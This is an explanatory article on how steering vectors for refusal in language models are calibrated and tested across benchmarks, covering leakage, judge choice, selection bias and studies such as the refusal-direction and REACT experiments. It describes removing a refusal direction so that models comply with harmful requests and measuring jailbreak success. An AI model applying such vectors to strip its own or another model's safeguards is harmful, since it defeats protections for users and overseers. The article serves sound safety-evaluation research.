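# Cross-dataset validation of attack and steering vectors in language-model safety experiments

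## What a calibrated vector is and how test data can leak into it

In cross-dataset validation, researchers fix an intervention on a language model and then test whether it works on collections of prompts they did not use to construct it. In safety research the intervention is often a vector, a list of numbers that researchers add to or remove from a model's internal state to change its behaviour. That behaviour is most often refusal, the trained tendency to decline harmful requests.

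The check matters because the claims are much broader than the samples behind them. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed a vector for each of 13 open chat models from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and concluded that a single direction governs refusal in all of them. That conclusion covers every harmful request anyone might type. It may well be right, but a good score on another hundred instructions from the same source would not show that it is. How much a test shows depends on what the new instructions share with the old ones.

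### From activations to a vector

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called the token's activation. Researchers can compare the activations that two different prompts produce at the same layer and token position. Chat models wrap the user's request in a template that puts a few fixed tokens after it. Arditi and colleagues read the activations at those closing tokens, where the model has processed the whole request but has not yet begun to answer.

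The vector itself comes from a subtraction known as the difference in means:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Here mean(harmful) and mean(harmless) are the average activations over the harmful and harmless prompts, both taken at the same address. Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands. If the harmful prompts average (2, 5) and the harmless ones (2, 1), then r = (0, 4). The first number has the same average in both classes, so it cancels, leaving only the second, which separates them. Researchers then add r to the model's activations to cause refusal, or remove it to weaken refusal.

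The subtraction keeps every average difference between the two classes, whatever its cause. If all the harmful prompts are commands and half of the harmless ones are questions, part of r reflects grammar. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) point out in *SORRY-Bench* that every unsafe prompt in AdvBench, a common source of calibration prompts, is phrased as a command. Collecting more prompts from the same source would reproduce the problem. The number of prompts may also matter less than one would guess. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), which argues against the single-direction account, describes a rerun on Gemma with 128 prompts per vector instead of 32. The steering scores changed by no more than 0.04 on any of 11 prompt sets. This suggests that sampling noise is small, but it doesn't show whether the vector depends on where the prompts came from.

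An "attack vector" here is an intervention vector that weakens refusal. In computer security the phrase means a route of attack, and some work on language-model safety uses it that way too. *Evaluating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to four types of attack prompt, with no activations involved.

### Calibration, selection and testing

The subtraction yields one candidate vector for each layer and token position. A model with 32 layers and five closing template tokens would give 160 candidates, and researchers have to choose among them. A careful experiment therefore needs three sets of prompts. Researchers compute the candidate vectors from the calibration set, then use a separate selection set to choose the layer, token position, intervention strength or any threshold. They use the test benchmark, a published prompt collection, only to evaluate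 the final intervention. Arditi and colleagues used 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts for selection, and filtered all their sets so that no instruction appeared in more than one.

Frozen transfer means applying the same vector with the same settings to a new benchmark without refitting anything. *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?* (2026) uses a strict version, building its vectors and choosing its method on one collection, WildGuardMix. The harmless half of the new test consists of 500 prompts from two other collections, XSTest and OR-Bench. The models' outputs on the new prompts cannot change the method, the vectors or the number of directions removed. Defensive vectors can be tested the same way. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) uses WildJailbreak to build vectors that push a model towards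 safe answers, then tests them on three other benchmarks.

Recalibration means computing a new vector from the new benchmark. This is a legitimate experiment, but a good result supports the method of computing vectors and leaves the original vector untested. Published comparisons can make it unclear whether a vector was recalibrated. *REINS* (2026) compares several defensive steering methods on outside benchmarks. One of them, CorrSteer-A, needs examples of the unsteered model refusing, and the paper attributes its improvement on two benchmarks to having more refusals there for calibration. CorrSteer-A was therefore apparently recalibrated on each benchmark, so its scores are not evidence that a frozen vector transfers to new benchmarks.

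### Routes of leakage

Leakage occurs whenever information about the test data influences the intervention or its settings. Suppose a researcher wants a vector that makes a cooking assistant answer in verse, computes it from 100 kitchen questions and tests it on 100 others.

The simplest kind of leakage is a prompt, such as "How long should I boil an egg?", that appears in both the calibration set and the test set. How much this inflates a score depends on the method. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, measured the effect for classifiers on tabular data, using the AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Copying a fifth of the test rows into the training data raised the AUC by 1.52 percentage points on average. The rise was 2.55 points for random forests, which can memorise single rows, and 0.65 for the more rigid logistic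 regression. A difference in means is more rigid still, because one prompt among 128 contributes less than one per cent of its class average. Roth (2026) found a similar pattern in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, a study of 2,047 tabular datasets. Duplicates helped naive Bayes least of six algorithms, and naive Bayes, like a difference in means, works from summaries of each class. A stray duplicate should therefore barely change a steering vector, but it no longer tests the vector on an unseen prompt.

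A paraphrase such as "What is the right boiling time for an egg?" is harder to catch, because a search for identical sentences would miss it. Yet an effect learned from one wording can carry over almost fully to close rewordings. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) took harmful requests from a safety-training set, had GPT-4o remove the harmful part, and reworded the innocent remainder at three increasing distances. Before training, a Llama 3 model without safety training refused fewer than 4% of these innocent requests at any distance. After training on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples, it refused 71.4% of the unreworded versions, 70.6% of the nearest rewordings, 64.3% of the middle ones and 45.4% of the furthest. These figures come from fine-tuning, so they don't apply directly to steering, but they suggest that a close paraphrase is nearly as poor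 a test as a copy. The rules of *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) forbid tuning on test items or on anything "semantically identical" to them.

Even after copies and paraphrases are removed, the test data may come from the same source collection as the calibration data. Suppose both sets of kitchen questions come from one cooking forum. No question occurs twice, but most of them open with "Hi everyone" and measure flour in cups, and the verse vector may work only on questions like that. A random split of the forum cannot expose the problem, because both halves share these features. Roth found a similar problem in datasets with genuine timestamps, where random splits overstated the classifiers' performance by 0.023 AUC on average compared with splits that respected time order. Ordinary cross-validation did not reveal the difference. The remedy is source-independent test data,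 which share no originating collection with the calibration data. Such data are scarcer than the number of published benchmarks suggests, since several benchmarks borrow prompts from one another.

Tuning settings on test scores is probably the most damaging mistake with steering vectors, because they have so many settings to choose. Suppose the researcher tries twenty strengths of the verse vector on the 100 test questions and reports the best result. If the true success rate is 50%, chance alone gives each score a standard error of five percentage points. If all twenty settings were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would be about nine points too high. The actual excess would be smaller, because every setting faces the same questions and the errors are therefore not independent. Roth also found that choosing among model configurations by their test scores raised the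 AUC by about 0.04 on average, and raised it in 92% of datasets. The part of the gain that comes from noise shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The median dataset in that study had about 1,900 rows, so noise can inflate scores more on safety benchmarks with 100 to 500 prompts. Roth says it is an open question how far measurements on tables apply to text, but picking the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result in both.

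Finally, a researcher can let test data influence her work by reading the test prompts during development, even if she computes no scores. For example, she might notice that many of the prompts concern bread and add bread questions to the calibration set. Before designing their defence, Lee and colleagues studied how harmful signals build up inside a model on prompts from JailbreakBench, and what they saw led them to make the steering strength vary. They later used JailbreakBench as one of their three test benchmarks. Their vectors came from other data and the influence of that early look is probably slight, but the results on the other two benchmarks are less exposed to this problem. Not all contact with test data does measurable damage. When Sharma standardised the columns of a table using test rows but not their labels, the average AUC changed by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

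### The benchmarks

Five prompt collections recur in this research. The oldest, AdvBench, was released alongside work on adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text that make a model comply when appended to a request. Many later studies used it to test refusal, according to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of prompt collections. The review describes AdvBench's prompts as curated by hand, but *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) says a language model generated them. The StrongREJECT paper also counts 24 of the 520 prompts that ask for bomb-making instructions. A calibration average over AdvBench therefore leans towards the topics it repeats.

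The later benchmarks address particular complaints about the earlier ones. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine incompatible evaluation set-ups in earlier work and wanted a common one. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) pairs each harmful request with a benign one on the same topic, which shows whether a model is merely reacting to alarming words. Xie and colleagues balanced their set by topic because older collections had far more prompts about fraud than about self-harm. The unit in HarmBench and JailbreakBench is the "behaviour", a harmful thing that an attacker tries to get a model to do, usually stated as one request.

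| Benchmark | Year | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2023 | 520 prompts | Testing adversarial suffixes; later a general refusal test |
| HarmBench | 2024 | 400 text behaviours (and 110 with images) | Comparing automated attacks and defences under one procedure |
| JailbreakBench | 2024 | 100 harmful behaviours, 100 benign counterparts | Reproducible comparison of attacks and defences |
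| StrongREJECT | 2024 | 313 prompts | Measuring whether an answer would be of real use to an attacker |
| SORRY-Bench | 2024 | 440 instructions, ten on each of 44 topics | Measuring refusal evenly across topics |

### Attack success rate and the judge

Researchers run the model on every request in the benchmark, with the intervention in place, and a judge marks each answer. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the judge says that the model complied:

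ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(qᵢ, yᵢ)

In this formula, n is the number of requests, qᵢ is a request, yᵢ is the model's answer to it, and J is 1 if the judge decides the model complied and 0 if not.

Small choices in the procedure affect the measured success rate. Mazeika and colleagues found that the maximum answer length alone could change the rate by up to 30%, and fixed the length at 512 tokens. The number of attempts also matters. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt. Over 90 attempts, the same attack has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once.

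The judge is almost always a program. The simplest kind searches the answer for stock phrases of refusal such as "I'm sorry" and counts everything else as compliance. Other judges are classifiers trained for the task, or large language models with written instructions. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 prompts and answers. Phrase matching agreed with the experts 56.0% of the time, and the language model Llama-3-70B agreed 90.7% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues found a far wider gap for attacks that translate the request into a less common language. Phrase matching gave a success rate of 96.0%, and a language model with the StrongREJECT instructions gave 2.7%. In one set of 50 answers that they read, 31 only translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps with it.

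Souly and colleagues designed their score around this problem:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

The term "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the judge rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 0 to 1. Refusals and meaningless answers both score 0. Compared with human ratings on the same scale, phrase matching overstated harmfulness by an average of 0.484, while the StrongREJECT judge overstated it by 0.012.

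Steering makes the distinction more important, because too large a change to the activations can leave a model unable to write coherently. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) therefore uses a judge that labels each answer as safe, jailbroken or incomprehensible. In a cross-dataset test, if the judge changes along with the benchmark, a fall in attack success rate from 80% to 50% could come from a vector that transfers badly or from a stricter judge, and a reader cannot tell which from the two numbers alone.

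## What a fresh prompt tests and what a fresh benchmark tests

Even with the same judge, a vector may score lower on new prompts than on its calibration set, because it fit either quirks of the particular prompts used to build it or features peculiar to the whole collection they came from. Fresh prompts from the same collection expose only the first problem, so exposing the second requires a different benchmark. The algebra below makes this distinction exact and shows what happens when a researcher picks the best of many vectors. The numbers in the worked examples are invented for illustration.

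### Fitting the calibration prompts

Let d be the true mean difference, which is the average activation over every harmful prompt the collection could supply minus the average over every harmless one. The researcher estimates d with r, the difference in means over n harmful and n harmless prompts, which equals d plus a sampling error e. Let S1 and S2 be the covariances of the activations within the two classes. The trace of a covariance, written tr, is the sum of the variances along all the dimensions, so it measures how widely the activations scatter around their class average. Averaging over n prompts divides each variance by n, so the expected squared length of e is (tr S1 + tr S2)/n.

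To measure how well r separates the classes, the researcher projects both class averages onto r and subtracts one result from the other. On the calibration prompts the difference between the class averages is r itself, so the gap is r·r, the squared length of r. On average,

gap on calibration prompts = |d|² + (tr S1 + tr S2)/n

Fresh prompts from the same collection have a mean difference of d plus a new error that is independent of e. The product of two independent errors averages out to zero, which leaves

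gap on fresh prompts = |d|²

Suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions, each with a variance of 1, and that n = 128 and |d|² = 64. Each trace is 4,096, so the extra term is 8,192/128 = 64. The expected gap is 128 on the calibration prompts and 64 on fresh ones. If the two classes did not differ, the expected gap would still be 64 on the calibration prompts, but it would be zero on fresh ones.

Statisticians dealt with this excess long before research on steering language models began. In *A two-sample test for high-dimensional data with applications to gene-set testing*, Chen and Qin (2010) tested whether two groups have the same mean when each subject supplies far more measurements than there are subjects. The squared distance between two sample means contains the product of every observation with itself, and those products cause the excess. Chen and Qin drop them and keep only products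 of different observations, so the expected value of the result is exactly |d|². Neuroscientists face the same problem when they compare patterns of brain activity. The remedy in *Statistical inference on representational geometries* is to estimate the difference twice from independent measurements and multiply the two estimates. Testing r on fresh prompts amounts to the same calculation.

The excess is probably smaller in real models than in the worked example. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) computed vectors for 36 behaviours from samples of 15 to 150 pairs of examples, and compared each with a vector computed from 500 pairs. At 150 pairs, the cosine similarity was above 0.95 for most of the behaviours (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). The smaller samples came from the same 500 pairs, which makes the vectors look more alike than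 independent ones would. Allowing for that, a cosine of 0.95 corresponds under the formula to an excess of about 16% in the calibration gap, compared with 85% in the worked example at the same sample size. Both members of a pair contained the same question with a different answer, which helped because differences of topic cancelled. Harmful and harmless requests seldom match this closely, and their averages are presumably noisier. Still, the small excess is consistent with the rerun on Gemma, in which quadrupling the number of prompts barely changed the steering scores.

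A large gap on the calibration set can be a bad sign. Bas and Novak (2025) found in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* that the raw difference between positive and negative activations shrank as they added examples, while steering improved. The formula predicts both effects. In the worked example, increasing n from 128 to 512 cuts the calibration gap from 128 to 80 but raises the cosine between r and d from about 0.71 to 0.89.

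Fitting does more damage when the true signal is weak. To study why a Llama model gets medical exam questions wrong, Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, trained a classifier to recognise three kinds of failure from the model's activations. When Liu computed three directions out of 4,096 and tested them on the same data, removing them cut the classifier's accuracy from 51.4% to 25.8%, while removing random directions had no effect. When Liu computed the directions on one half of the data and tested them on the other, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, so the larger drop is not strong evidence that the classifier relies on those directions.

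### Signal that belongs to one benchmark

Fresh prompts remove the sampling error and leave d untouched, but d is only the true difference for one collection. Call that collection benchmark A, and write

d = s + a

where s is the part of the difference that A has in common with another benchmark, B, and a is peculiar to A. Benchmark B has its own true difference, s + b. Suppose that s, a and b are all at right angles to one another, and that |s|² = 40 and |a|² = 24. Fresh prompts from A give an expected gap of (s + a)·(s + a) = 40 + 24 = 64. Prompts from B give (s + a)·(s + b) = 40, because every other product is zero.

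As with the cooking forum, a random split of A cannot expose this loss, because a still counts in full when a vector computed on one half is tested on the other. The table continues the example and shows that a larger sample brings the first two gaps together but does not change the last.

| Prompts per class (n) | Gap on calibration prompts | Gap on fresh prompts from A | Gap on benchmark B |
|---|---|---|---|
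| 32 | 320 | 64 | 40 |
| 128 | 128 | 64 | 40 |
| 512 | 80 | 64 | 40 |
| 2,048 | 68 | 64 | 40 |

The right angles are assumed for simplicity, and real benchmarks may not have them. If b also has a squared length of 24 and a cosine of 0.5 with a, their dot product adds 12, raising the gap on B from 40 to 52. The extra 12 might come from something irrelevant, such as a shared tendency to use commands rather than questions. The component s can also include features unrelated to harm, because it contains whatever A and B have in common. A good score on B is therefore weaker evidence when B resembles A in style, and weaker still when one includes prompts taken from the other.

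The harmless prompts matter as much as the harmful ones because d is a difference between the two. Arditi and colleagues took their harmless prompts for calibration, selection and testing from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. If Alpaca has a peculiar style, that style enters the vector with a minus sign, and changing only the harmful benchmark would not reveal it.

There is good evidence that datasets have recognisable characteristics, and the oldest comes from computer vision. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple classifier to identify which of 12 well-known image datasets a picture came from, a task they called "Name That Dataset". The classifier did much better than chance, which should have been hard if all 12 were fair samples of the visual world. They also proposed judging a dataset by training on it and testing on others. *A Decade's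 Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) repeated the task with three much larger and more varied datasets. A modern network identified the right one for 84.7% of held-out images, where guessing would give 33%. The images were new to the network, so this result directly demonstrates that a held-out split preserves a dataset's recognisable characteristics.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, examined what the signature consists of. They noticed that 20 human experts had scored only 45.4% on the same three collections, while a network with just 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. They traced much of the network's success to image resolution, which differs between the collections and leaves faint marks even after resizing. When they grouped the images by content instead, the groups matched the collections hardly better than chance. The finding makes the collections look less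 different in substance, but it doesn't make a random split safer to rely on, because a model can exploit a meaningless mark as easily as a meaningful one.

Text collections carry signatures too, and language models represent them. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, gathered 18 collections of malicious and benign prompts, ran them through Llama 3.1 8B and trained a classifier to identify each prompt's source from features of the activations. The classifier was right 96.6% of the time. Six of the collections contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so for those 11 any feature that identifies the source also identifies the label. Calibration sets for refusal vectors usually have this design, with harmful prompts from one source and harmless prompts from another. Fomin's result doesn't measure the length of a, since a classifier can identify a source from a very small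 difference, but it makes a length of zero hard to believe. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that detectors of malicious prompts that exceed 98% accuracy on familiar collections lose between 15 and 99 points on others, and signatures of this kind may be the reason.

### Choosing the best of many vectors

In practice, researchers compute many vectors and keep one, and this selection adds its own bias. For Llama 3 8B, Arditi and colleagues computed a vector at each of five token positions in each of 32 layers. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a vector might merely block the words that open a refusal, and compared the 130 candidates from the remaining 26 layers on 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts.

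If each of 130 candidates truly succeeds on half of all requests, and the researcher scores each one independently on 32 prompts, a single score has a standard error of about nine percentage points. The highest of the 130 scores is on average about 2.6 standard errors above the true rate, so the best candidate appears to succeed about 73% of the time, although it is no better than the others. The figure would be about 64% with 10 candidates, and about 57% with 130 candidates and 320 prompts each.

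*Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) calls this excess selection-induced bias. An estimate can be unbiased for each candidate on its own and still be too high for the winner, because a candidate wins partly by being lucky. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) describes the bias as small when there are few candidates and potentially severe when there are very many. According to *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026), which treats several models scored on the same data, the bias builds up mostly while no candidate is clearly ahead and the sample is small, as it is with thirty-two prompts.

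Selection should inflate the winning score less for real steering vectors than in the example. The main reason is that all the vectors face the same prompts, as the twenty strengths of the verse vector do, so a lucky draw of easy requests raises every score together. Vectors from neighbouring layers are also similar and tend to succeed and fail on the same requests. If every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.75, the excess would halve, from about 23 points to about 11, and if all the vectors were identical, there would be no excess. Real candidates also differ in quality. If one truly succeeded 95% of the time and the others 50%, it would nearly always win, and luck would add almost nothing to its score. Arditi and colleagues selected on a continuous estimate of how likely the model was to refuse, which gives more information per prompt than a count of successes, so the 73% is not an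 estimate for their experiment.

A third set of prompts removes the bias, whatever its size. The researcher chooses the winner before scoring any test prompts, so the luck that helped it win is unrelated to its luck on the test. In the example, the winner's expected score on new prompts is 50%. *BRIDGE* (2026), which concerns the approval of updates to clinical models, lists using separate data for selection and evaluation among the standard remedies. A third set cannot improve the choice itself. If noise on the selection set led the researcher to choose an inferior vector, the test only provides an unbiased score for that vector.

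Without the separation, a classifier can score highly on a test even when there is nothing to learn. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, a guide for psychiatric brain imaging, describes a simulation with two classes of 80 samples and 20,000 features of random noise. No classifier can do better than chance on such data. When the researchers used all the samples to pick the features that best separated the classes, before dividing the samples into training and test sets, the test accuracy was 91%. When they picked features using only the training set, it was between 45% and 56%.

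Reusing data does not always cause this problem. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* objects to the blanket rule that an analyst may use data only once. It cites an earlier paper on such "double dipping", according to which reuse does damage when the test statistic and the selection criterion are not independent under the null hypothesis. If a researcher used the test prompts to find the layer at which steering is fastest, she would be reusing them, but there is no reason to think that speed is related to success. If she instead chose the layer with the most successes and then reported those successes, her reuse would meet the condition.

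Mistakes of this kind are common. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) collected 20 papers from 17 fields that had found errors in their own field's literature. The errors affected 329 papers in total, and every field had cases of leakage. The survey defines leakage as any spurious relationship between inputs and target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. Under that broad definition, the peculiar part of benchmark A is also leakage, even when no test prompt has influenced the vector.

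### Choosing for a source nobody has seen

A separate selection set from benchmark A gives an unbiased comparison of how candidates do on A, but the vector that does best there may not be the best one for other benchmarks. Suppose vector X has a shared part of 40 and a peculiar part of 24, as before, and vector Y has a shared part of 50 and a peculiar part of 6. X beats Y by 64 to 56 on fresh prompts from A, but Y would have won by 50 to 40 on B. Adding prompts from A would make the researcher more confident in X, without showing that Y does better on B.

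This is a familiar difficulty in domain generalisation, the study of how to train on data from several sources, or domains, so that a model works on a new one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) sets out three ways to choose a model's settings:

- Hold back part of every training domain and choose the model that does best on the held-back parts. This assumes that the test data will resemble the training data, and it is the method that picks X.
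- Leave out each training domain in turn, train on the rest, and average the scores on the domains left out. A setting that relies on one domain's habits does badly when that domain is absent.
- Choose by the scores on data from the test domain. The paper calls this an oracle and allows it only 20 tries per algorithm.

Choosing settings on the test domain can make a method look much better than it is. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) describes an earlier case involving Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour is a misleading clue to the label. Special training methods had seemed to help, but most of the improvement disappeared once researchers stopped using the test domain to choose settings. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) measures this leakage as the difference in test accuracy between choosing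 settings on the test domain (the oracle) and choosing them on data that resemble the training set. The difference shrank as the number of test domains grew, since the same settings can hardly suit the quirks of several domains at once.

The clinical paper also tries setting one domain aside purely for selection, as a compromise. Arditi and colleagues did something similar with their harmful prompts. They took the calibration prompts from AdvBench and two other collections, and the selection prompts from a part of HarmBench reserved for validation. A layer that worked only on prompts like AdvBench's would have been at a disadvantage. However, they also tested on HarmBench's remaining prompts, which share a source with the selection set, so their results on JailbreakBench are the cleaner test of the choice of layer.

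### Separation is not behaviour

The gaps above are distances between activations, but safety researchers want to know what the model will write. A smaller gap may not change the output. If a model stopped refusing whenever the gap exceeded 30, the fall from 64 to 40 would leave the attack success rate unchanged. If it stopped refusing only above 50, the vector would work on every prompt from A and fail on B.

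Studies disagree about whether wide separation predicts good steering. Bas and Novak found essentially no correlation across 50 behaviours (r = −0.045), while *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that separation did predict success across its 36. The results may be compatible, because the two papers measured separation differently. Bas and Novak used the raw difference between the class averages. The other paper divided that difference by the spread within the classes, so a wide gap between two very scattered classes counted for less. The behaviours and the scoring also differed, and nobody seems to have run both measures on the same set.

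In other experiments, the activations contained information that did not help with steering. When a model answered a question wrongly, Liu could tell from its activations whether it usually gets that question right, though only a little better than by always guessing the more common class. He then tried 29 ways of steering the model towards the correct answer, and none reliably helped. The same code did work for steering refusal. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe (a simple classifier that reads activations) that detects whether a model treats a statement as true, and broke its direction into many features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

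Conversely, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes vectors that make a model perform a task even though the task cannot be decoded from the activations at that point with the model's own output layer. A small gap therefore does not prove that a vector will fail.

Refusal may be a favourable case. Liu measured how separate two kinds of vector are from the directions a model needs for its ordinary work, on a scale from 0 to 1. The refusal vector scored 0.999 and the medical-error vector at most 0.21. This compares only two points, but it agrees with the general experience that refusal is easy to steer. The algebra can only explain why a vector might fail to transfer. To find out whether it transfers, researchers have to run the model on the new benchmark and judge its answers.

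### One benchmark is one draw

Prompts within a benchmark are at least roughly like draws from a common pool, so using more of them gives a more precise score. Benchmarks themselves are not drawn from a pool, because nobody has a list of all the collections of harmful requests that people might write, or a rule for sampling from it. Researchers choose them because they are well known and easy to obtain. A confidence interval computed from B's prompts therefore describes uncertainty only about B.

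In the worked example, the cosine between a and b was 0.5 and the gap was 52. If three researchers each tested the same vector on a different benchmark, with cosines of 0.5, 0 and −0.5, they would find gaps of 52, 40 and 28. Each could make her figure as precise as she liked by adding prompts, but the three gaps would still differ.

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tests vectors meant to make models acknowledge, in their written reasoning, a hint planted in the question. The paper trains vectors on several sets of exam questions and tests each vector on all the sets. With Qwen 3.5 9B, steering worked consistently only on GPQA, but there it worked whichever set the vector came from. A researcher who chose GPQA as her outside benchmark would have concluded that these vectors transfer well. With almost any other choice, she would have seen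 little effect and might have blamed poor transfer, even though the vectors also did little on the question sets they were trained on.

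## Vectors fixed on one collection and tested on other benchmarks

Much later work on refusal vectors divides prompts as Arditi and colleagues did. Their design only partly separates the benchmarks used to fit the vectors from those used to test them. Some later studies separate them more fully, while others fit and test on a single collection.

### The refusal-direction split

Arditi and colleagues used harmful prompts from five collections, after filtering out overlaps with the tests:

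| Use | Harmful prompts | Collection |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 128 | AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023 |
| Selection | 32 | HarmBench, validation part |
| Test | 100 | JailbreakBench |
| Test | 159 | HarmBench, test part |

MaliciousInstruct is a set of harmful instructions from an earlier study of jailbreaks, and TDC2023 comes from a red-teaming competition.

On JailbreakBench, the unmodified models refused nearly every request. Removing the refusal direction from their activations made them refuse far less often, and a safety classifier marked many of their answers as unsafe. This happened across 13 models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, which is good evidence that the effect generalizes across models. The evidence that it generalizes across prompts is weaker, because every model received the same 100 requests and any peculiarity of JailbreakBench would affect all 13 results.

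The HarmBench results were less uniform. The intervention did well on Qwen models with or without the default system prompt (the instructions that precede a user's request), but its success rate on Llama 2 models depended heavily on whether the prompt was present. A researcher who included the prompt on one benchmark and omitted it on another could easily mistake the difference for a failure to transfer.

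Only one of the two tests, JailbreakBench, used a new collection, because HarmBench had also supplied the selection prompts. This overlap probably biases the HarmBench results only slightly, since the 32 selection prompts could affect the choice of layer and token position but could not shift the vector itself towards HarmBench's style.

Some later studies still tested vectors on benchmarks other than the one they came from, as Lee, Han and Kim did with their defensive vectors from WildJailbreak. Others split one collection into separate sets for building and testing the vectors. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used 420 AdvBench prompts for calibration and 100 for testing, and added prompts from MaliciousInstruct, TDC2023 and JailbreakBench to the calibration set. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) divided the 400 text behaviours in HarmBench into 320 for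 training and 80 for testing.

AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench were each used as calibration data in one of these studies and as test data in another, so none of them could serve as an outside test for all three interventions.

### REACT's calibration and test sets

One of the best documented cross-dataset tests is in *REACT* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which steers reasoning models towards refusing harmful requests. These models write out a chain of thought before they answer. After the model has written the first three tokens of its reasoning, a simple classifier called the gate reads the activation at the third token and determines whether the request needs steering. If it does, the researchers add a vector to that activation once and do not intervene again. The main experiment used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its R1 reasoning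 model.

The calibration set consists of 170 pairs. Each pair has a safe and an unsafe response to the same request, so subtracting one from the other cancels differences of topic. The requests come from the public data of CAST, an earlier method that steers only when a request looks suspicious, and those data follow the topic list of SORRY-Bench. Zhang and colleagues took the difference in means between the safe and unsafe responses as their initial vector, then adjusted it on 32 of the pairs to make the safe continuations more likely and the unsafe ones less likely.

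Only 47 of the 170 pairs contribute to the starting vector. In the other 123, the two responses open with the same three tokens, so their activations at the third token are identical and add nothing to the difference. The starting vector, a plain difference in means, still worked well at full strength, producing safe outputs for 80.83% of the requests in the main test, compared with 78.51% for a vector with the further adjustment. At half strength, the adjustment helped, with safe outputs for 79.61% of requests, compared with 36.14% without it.

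The researchers ran the main test on StrongREJECT. They had consulted 40 of its 313 prompts while developing the method, so they removed those and tested on the rest. The remaining 273 prompts come from a different source than the calibration data, but what the researchers learned from the 40 removed prompts still influenced the method, much as HarmBench influenced the choice of layer in the refusal-direction study.

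According to an appendix, the token was also chosen using the test prompts, in an experiment that compared five token positions. On StrongREJECT, the gains in safe outputs at the five positions were about 6, 41, 50, 0 and −2 percentage points, with standard deviations of one to five points across three runs. The third token's lead was large enough that luck can have added very little to its score. The choice of layer is even less of a concern. Zhang and colleagues took layer 20 from a pilot version, and when they later tried five layers, the share of safe outputs stayed between 77% and 81%.

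A second test pool contains 450 harmful requests on 45 topics. It comes from the CAST data too, so it shares an origin with the calibration set, though no request occurs in both. A third set has 500 harmless instructions. Zhang and colleagues searched all the sets for identical prompts, ignoring differences in capitals, spacing and character encoding, and found the following overlaps:

| | Gate data (900) | StrongREJECT (273) | Related pool (450) | Harmless test (500) |
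|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector calibration (170) | 88 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate data (900) | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| StrongREJECT (273) | – | – | 2 | 0 |
| Related pool (450) | – | – | – | 0 |

The zeros rule out copies but not paraphrases, which the researchers did not look for. The 88 shared prompts make up more than half of the vector's calibration requests, and all of them are also in the gate's training data. The vector and the gate are therefore likely to have the same blind spots, because a kind of request missing from one set is probably missing from the other. This overlap does not contaminate any test score, and the two prompts shared between the harmful test sets are too few to matter.

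### Results on the independent and related sets

Zhang and colleagues counted an output as safe only if the classifier Llama Guard 3 approved both the reasoning and the final answer. They also fitted several rival methods to the same calibration data. The table gives averages over three runs, in per cent:

| Intervention | Safe outputs, StrongREJECT | Safe outputs, related pool | Harmless requests refused |
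|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.06 | 47.48 | 5.33 |
| AlphaSteer, adapted | 31.87 | 47.63 | 5.60 |
| CAST, adapted | 65.08 | 70.00 | 5.47 |
| Gated edit at the end of the prompt | 71.31 | 69.85 | 5.47 |
| REACT without its gate | 82.05 | 75.11 | 10.67 |
| REACT | 82.05 | 74.96 | 5.40 |

The vector clearly works on requests from a collection not used to calibrate it. The 53-point rise is too large to be sampling error, since a rate of 82% on 273 prompts has a standard error of about 2.3 points.

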